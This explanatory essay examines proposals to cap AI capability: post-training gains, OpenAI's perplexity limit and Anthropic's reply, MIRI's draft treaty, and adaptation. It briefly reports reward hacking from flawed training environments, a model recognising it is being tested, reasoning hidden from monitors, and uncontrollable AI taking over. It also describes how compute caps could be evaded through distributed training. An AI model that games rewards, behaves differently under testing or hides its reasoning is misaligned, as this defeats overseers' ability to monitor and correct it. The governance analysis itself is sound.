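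China could also make up for worse chips with cheaper electricity. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that a chip that is a quarter as efficient can still compete, at least for running models, if its electricity costs less than a quarter as much. This calculation leaves out the price of the chips and the difficulty of linking more of them together for training. Still, over ten years, a country with cheap power and growing factories could overcome a 3.5-fold shortage in several ways. A permanent American cap would have to withstand all of them, while a laboratory that had only slowed down could respond to each one as it appeared.

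## Whether AI held at tool level stays at tool level

The overtaking times so far are based on the assumption that capability at the frozen frontier stays fixed, but people can keep improving a model after its main training run. If the leaders stopped just short of general, autonomous agents, someone might turn their last models into such agents without a large training run.

### Three ways to improve a finished model

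Developers can train an existing model further on a much smaller budget than pre-training requires. Pre-training covers text of every kind, while later training can focus on one skill, such as fixing software.

They can also build software around the model. A program gives the model a goal and a list of commands, such as searching the web or running code. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The model's weights stay the same, but a system that could only answer questions can now carry out a task with many steps.

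Finally, they can use more computation on each answer. The model might reason at length before answering, or answer the same question a hundred times so that a checking program can pick the best attempt.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed published results for five types of improvement: tool use, better prompts, software that organizes the model's work, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. It converted each result into a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, a twentyfold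 gain equals 2.7 years of that progress. However, different methods help with different tasks, so a developer can't simply multiply the gains together.

Training done on top of a base model has since become more expensive and much more powerful. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised its open-weight base model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. The company later said that turning the base model into R1 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of what training the base model had cost. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, so the university group with 150 chips could do the same work in about six weeks.

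Extra computation at the time of use can bring gains of similar size. OpenAI's o1 went from roughly 20 to 80 percent on AIME when it used about a hundred times as much computation per answer. This cost recurs with every answer, so a trailing developer might at first be able to run such a system only occasionally. But even if costs fell only 4.7-fold a year, the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for older capabilities, a hundredfold difference in cost would disappear in about three years.

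These methods have probably contributed a lot to recent progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove they caused it.

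### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems restricted to giving information would lose out to systems that act. Part of his argument is economic. A program that only recommends trades has to wait for a person to approve each one, so firms that let the program trade by itself will tend to win.

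Gwern also argues that agents are better at thinking than tools are. Deciding what to look up, which calculation to run next, when to stop and what new data to collect are all actions. A program that can only interpret the medical scan it receives will do worse on hard cases than one that can also request a second scan from another angle. A developer who wants only accurate answers therefore has a reason to let the system act. A leader-only cap would leave both incentives in place for everyone behind the frontier.

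One reply is that freedom to act does little for a system with too little knowledge of the world. The developers of a protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2, for example, could improve its predictions by training it on more kinds of molecule, or by running it many times on a protein and keeping the best prediction. They could also connect it to software that proposes new proteins and tests them automatically. The resulting system would have some autonomy within biochemistry, but it would have no knowledge of money, computers or people, and no amount of extra computation would provide it. It could become dangerous if somebody used it to make a toxin, but it wouldn't become a general agent.

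A general language model already has the knowledge that the protein predictor lacks, because its training text covers how companies work, how to write programs and how people plan. It mainly lacks autonomy. Much of that comes from software and later training, which cost less than the pre-training that supplies most of the model's generality.

The reply was still somewhat persuasive for early language models. In 2023, hobbyists ran GPT-4 in software loops like those described above, the best known being Auto-GPT, but the resulting agents usually got stuck on long tasks. Reliability was a large part of the problem. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Once a model's reliability per step is near that range, a modest improvement from later training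 can turn a poor agent into a useful one.

A cap that allowed only narrow systems would therefore be much more stable than one that also allowed general models as long as nobody ran them as agents. Aguirre's hope that companies would turn to smaller, more specialized models fits a cap of the first kind. But the most popular AI products are general language models, and a cap that allowed them would leave trailing developers only the part of the work that takes fewer resources.

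### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Any cap on capability needs a measure, and the choice of measure determines which models the cap stops. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a cap in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They favor measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

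The loss used in earlier sections is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two express the same thing. Developers measure perplexity on text the model has not seen. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, while 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations.

The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses intelligence gained by learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is what to track. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

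According to scores that Pachocki published, OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. He expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. Reaching 0.70 would take a drop only slightly larger than the one between those two models. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he says he would set a first limit that developers could not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

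### Kaplan's reply

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied and published the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures behind it in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves"). The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

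| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. A low loss indicates that a model probably has at least a certain level of capability, but a high loss doesn't rule out greater capability.

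In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Pachocki's graph as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A change in how OpenAI's models split up text may distort that comparison. If the comparison is roughly right, a perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress from agents that got stuck to the working agents of late 2025.

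In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. He measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a linear model that predicts capability score from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so a perplexity cap would have cut their rate of improvement by about half. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, or to a world where post-training is the only legal way to improve.

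Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how training winds down, or train the model to do something slightly different from predicting the next word, and still end up with an equally good product. Customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad test of finished capability is harder, because the company has to either sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any word containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

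Honest companies could also get different results. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes each piece easier to predict. Ivanov corrected for this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test.

The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push laboratories toward smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one rewards the model can teach it to seek high scores by bad means. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

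Kaplan also compared four recent Claude models given the same later training. In automated audits, the score for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which means nobody can monitor it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

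Of the three objections, the first has the best evidence and matters most here, since it applies even if every laboratory is honest. The proposal would still be of some use. Larsen and colleagues share much of the criticism but still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

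A limit on training compute would miss even more. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments had based their rules on the assumption that AI improves through larger pre-training runs. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify frontier models. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and reinforcement learning.

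### How much margin a frozen frontier would need

If finished models keep getting better, the leaders have to stop below the dangerous level, by a margin that depends on how long the freeze has to last. Ivanov's rate is a starting point for estimating that margin, but it covers only 18 months, all after reasoning models already existed. The step from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points in less than a year with almost no change in loss, and a careful regulator would allow for another step of that size. The table shows the margin with and without such a step, and converts it into years of progress at the recent pace of open-weight models. The 22 points come from Anthropic's version of the index, so the right-hand column is especially rough.

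| Length of the freeze | Margin at 6.9 points a year | Margin with one more large step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 points (0.5 years of progress) | 29 points (2.2 years) |
| 2 years | 14 points (1.0 years) | 36 points (2.7 years) |
| 5 years | 35 points (2.6 years) | 57 points (4.2 years) |
| 10 years | 69 points (5.2 years) | 91 points (6.8 years) |

The true figures could be higher or lower. If pre-training were off limits, many more researchers would work on later training and on software for agents, which would speed up those gains. But many of the models in Ivanov's data probably learned from closed models that kept improving, and a freeze would end that. The gains anyone can get from a given base model are presumably also limited. OpenAI has improved its pre-training considerably since GPT-5.3, which suggests it didn't think later training was enough by itself.

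If the aim is to keep AI at tool level, even the smaller margins are gone, because the leaders' models already work as agents. The leaders would have to withdraw models to create any margin. If the dangerous level is a system that can automate AI research, some margin may remain, but nobody knows how much. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

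A limit on finished models could also let unused progress build up. Larsen and colleagues expect that if the leaders kept finding better methods they weren't allowed to use, those methods could leak or be stolen, or a company could use them to advance suddenly once the limit loosened. Trailing developers under no limit could apply a leaked method immediately.

The margin could be smaller if the frozen models stayed closed, because their developers would decide who could train them further and could cut off a customer who was running a dangerous agent. But under a leader-only cap, that control would help only until a trailing developer built a model that matched the frozen frontier and released its weights. Anyone with a modest budget could then try to improve that model. So even leaders that never released their weights would have to stop far enough below the dangerous level that a model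 as capable as their last would be safe for anyone to run or train further.

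## What a lasting cap would have to cover

A limit on the leaders alone leaves out other countries, small clusters of chips, further training of finished models and research on algorithms. People who expect such a limit to fail have proposed regimes that would cover all of these. The most detailed is the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets a limit of 10^24 operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and his colleagues therefore want a halt, potentially for decades, until researchers can build it safely.

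### The draft treaty, part by part

Each part of the treaty would block a different route past a frozen frontier.

| Part of the treaty | Limit | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | All countries, led by the United States and China | Overtaking by developers outside the cap |
| New training runs | None above 10^24 operations | Using better methods in ever larger runs |
| Further training of existing models | None above 10^23 operations | Turning finished models into more capable ones |
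| Monitored training | Approval needed from 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Smaller developers using newly discovered methods |
| Unregistered chips | At most 16 H100s or the equivalent | Secret training on small clusters |
| Research | Limits on work on general training methods, scattered training and AI chips | The yearly fall in the compute needed |

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt might gain a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. They therefore propose denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out of the halt, and allowing military action as a last resort against anyone building superintelligence.

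A developer planning a run in the monitored range would first have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so a new algorithm would be of little use until the treaty's technical body had accepted it.

The separate limit on existing models covers improvements people make after a model's main training run. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and the weights of many are public. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they might prevent large changes to them. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning would have been a borderline case. It took about 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the limit, if its chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, but chips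 often average less than that when generating text, so the true total may have been lower. The training limits also don't cover better prompts or software that turns a model into an agent. The technical body would watch for gains from these and could tighten the rules in response.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a registered facility. The university group with 150 chips would still own its chips and could use them remotely. By the treaty's own calculation, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the outright ban at 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size would be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite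 difficult below 100.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that limits on hardware would leave most research on algorithms possible, so the treaty directly restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

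### How fast a training limit would have to fall

Aguirre proposes a much higher limit of 10^27 operations, along with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 operations or 10^18 a second. He describes these numbers as adjustable. The limits would hardly restrain today's leaders, since Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the models it released in 2026. If nobody lowered the 10^27 limit, it would also allow more capable models every year.

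An earlier proposal shows the problem with a fixed number. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 operations, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. In Scher's data on catch-up progress, the compute needed to match GPT-4's score fell about 150-fold by July 2025, to less than 2 × 10^23. If research had continued at the same pace under the cap, developers could have matched GPT-4 with less than a fifth of the compute allowed.

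Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs in a TIME essay, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2023). He wanted governments to set a ceiling on training compute and lower it over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. He was willing to consider one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would have dropped it if it complicated the ban.

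Suppose governments start with a limit of 10^24 operations and want to hold capability at the level that this much compute can reach today. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year, the limit after t years has to be

10^24 / a^t

At a = 3, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 4 × 10^21 after five. At a = 20, it falls to 5 × 10^22 after one year and 2.5 × 10^21 after two. The table shows when the limit would fall to what various kinds of hardware can compute in a year.

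| Hardware | Operations in a year | Years until the limit falls this far at a = 3 | Years at a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 × 10^23 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| One H100 | 3 × 10^22 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| One gaming card | 3 × 10^21 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| One laptop | 3 × 10^19 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

After 5.3 years at the slower rate, or 1.9 years at the faster one, enforcing the limit would mean controlling how a great many people use their gaming graphics cards.

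A gaming card could train a dangerous system only after these dates, because the starting limit includes a safety margin. If such a system would take 10^26 operations with today's methods, it would be another 4.2 years at a = 3, or 1.5 years at a = 20, before a card could train one in a year of running time. The real dates could be later still, because a gaming card has little memory and some methods save less compute in small runs than in large ones.

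The limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink as well. To hold constant the capability a hidden cluster could reach, governments would have to cut the 16-chip allowance to about five chips after one year at a = 3. The allowance would fall below one H100 after two and a half years at a = 3, or after 11 months at a = 20.

If restrictions on research stopped four-fifths of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the limit would take 26 years instead of 5.3 to reach a gaming card at the slower rate, and about 10 years instead of 1.9 at the faster rate. Restrictions that are far from perfect could therefore still make a large difference.

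### Why waiting could make a cap impossible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also helped write the treaty, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. His plan focuses on training because it is much easier to control than the use of trained models. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies of the weights during training, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted.

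Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it. The same applies to a model that can automate AI research, even if it can't cause harm directly, because running it could produce better algorithms without any large training run.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that simply running existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is now out of date because AI agents already do so much of the research at the leading laboratories. A treaty signed today might have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

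Barnett lists 15 developments that could weaken a government's ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. He puts algorithmic progress in his worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse. A government can seize chips or decide to accept inspections, but it can't make people forget a method that is already in published papers and shared code.

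He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He cites rates of progress from 3 to 60 times a year, which would reduce the compute needed by 1.7-fold to 7.7-fold over six months. For a short pause, governments could accept losing some of their safety margin and not restrict research.

Nobody can predict when it will be too late to act, so Barnett wants governments to prepare before they decide whether to impose a cap. They could track chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few countries and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would give governments much of the information and equipment they would need to stop AI development later, without stopping it now.

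### Training spread over many small sites

Limits on cluster size work best if developers need all their chips in one place. In distributed training, each site can train its own copy of a model on part of the data, and the sites periodically combine their changes. When Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model over the internet, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Developers trying to avoid detection could exchange updates even less often.

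A developer could evade a cap by dividing a run among several cloud companies so that each saw only a small job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones that the bank doesn't have to report. If the computing sites belonged to many independent owners, governments would also have no single operator to shut down.

By the treaty's figures, one unregistered set of 16 H100s would need two years for a run of 10^24 operations. Eight such sets could finish in three months, using chips that cost about $4 million in 2025. A run of 10^26 operations would take 200 sets a year and require about $100 million worth of chips. These figures assume that slow connections between sites waste no time, so the real costs would be higher. Many governments and large companies could afford this, but few amateurs could.

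The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, so the whole operation would be illegal, but enforcers would still have to find it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory in unregistered clusters, lowering the maximum number of chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends forensic accounting and whistleblower programs.

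Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers. They also see promise in limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside connection too slow for training a model jointly with other groups. The group could still answer users' questions, because text requires far less data than the updates exchanged in training.

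Governments can easily find the largest data centers at present, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out. Legal developers have good reason to keep building them, but people evading a ban would choose smaller sites. Mueller takes the most sceptical view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing". He thinks a state would need total control of computing infrastructure to govern it, which he considers unrealistic at best.

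### Objections to a universal cap

Even people who worry about AI may find this much monitoring unacceptable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that extraordinary measures need an especially strong justification. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. AI chips are now a similar bottleneck, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

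Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong, and they doubt it would even be possible. They propose restricting the work of a fairly small number of researchers so that governments never have to monitor everyone else. They also argue that superintelligence could give one to ten people unprecedented power, which they consider a greater threat to freedom than the treaty. This argument has little force for anyone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or far off, since they would expect the surveillance to do harm and bring little benefit.

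A universal cap would also rule out some useful AI. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical systems. But the treaty would prohibit training a new general model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train and is now nearly two years old. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable.

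Secret state programs are a harder problem. A government might hide chips in military facilities before a ban took effect. The treaty allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But a council must approve them unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own facilities.

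Each side would still have its own intelligence agencies, and a veto would make the other suspicious. Barnett adds that a secret program would have trouble recruiting top researchers without anyone noticing. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Scher and Thiergart think determined governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, using physical inspections to make up for immature technology. Most of the technical methods still need years of development. More efficient algorithms would also make a secret program easier to hide, because it would need fewer chips and people.

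Ideas may be harder to police than chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track that many people. Most researchers would obey the law, and a ban on funding and publication would discourage many of the rest. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

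The treaty's commentary cites as a precedent a 1946 American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The legal basis for applying such a rule to private citizens is uncertain. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

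Research restrictions would be least effective against a few people working on an entirely different kind of AI with ordinary hardware, which is the scenario Byrnes expects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies might miss such a group. Automated research could also be hard to detect. Prime Intellect's trial with AI agents used 14,000 chip-hours, which a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could supply in 37 days, and interviews with human researchers might not reveal the work.

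### Preparing for AI to spread

Some people conclude that governments should accept that AI capabilities will spread and prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. To watch the most advanced systems, a government can concentrate on the few developers with enormous clusters. But if it wants to keep everyone from having an AI that can help a novice make smallpox, it has to control more people every year as the cost of developing one falls.

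She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying indefinitely to keep dangerous AI from spreading would become similarly intrusive and would still fail.

Her alternative uses the "adaptation buffer", her name for much the same delay that Heim and Pilz call the critical period. During this time, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments could help power and water companies improve their computer security, and encourage developers to build defensive tools with the best models. They could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. They could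 also lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models or by forecasting dangerous capabilities.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for reducing the harm that a given spread of AI would cause. They argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. They see adaptation as a complement to such controls.

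Toner's approach could work well during the early years of a leader-only cap. Defenders would know which capabilities were coming, because the leaders' frozen models would already have them. They would have until trailing developers caught up to prepare, unless someone stole or released the leaders' weights. But once a trailing developer passed the frozen frontier, new capabilities could appear first at a company or government with no duty to test for them or warn anyone. Defenders might then have no stronger model to help them prepare.

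The buffer may also be too short. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, so defenders have less than a year to fix systems that may take many years to replace. Some attacks may also be much easier to carry out than to prevent. In biotechnology, for example, Heim and Pilz say that even a better model might not be enough for defense. They therefore want governments to be ready to restrict access to compute when a capability strongly favors attackers. Toner also accepts some temporary restrictions and warns that adaptation might fail if AI advances very fast.

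Adaptation is weakest against AI that people can't control, a risk Toner says her argument doesn't cover. Societies have long dealt with criminals who misuse new tools, and they can often learn from early attacks. Machines more capable than people would be new to them, and if one took control, they might have no chance to learn from the mistake. A cap at tool level is largely meant to prevent this, so better cybersecurity and vaccine stockpiles could supplement the cap but not replace it.
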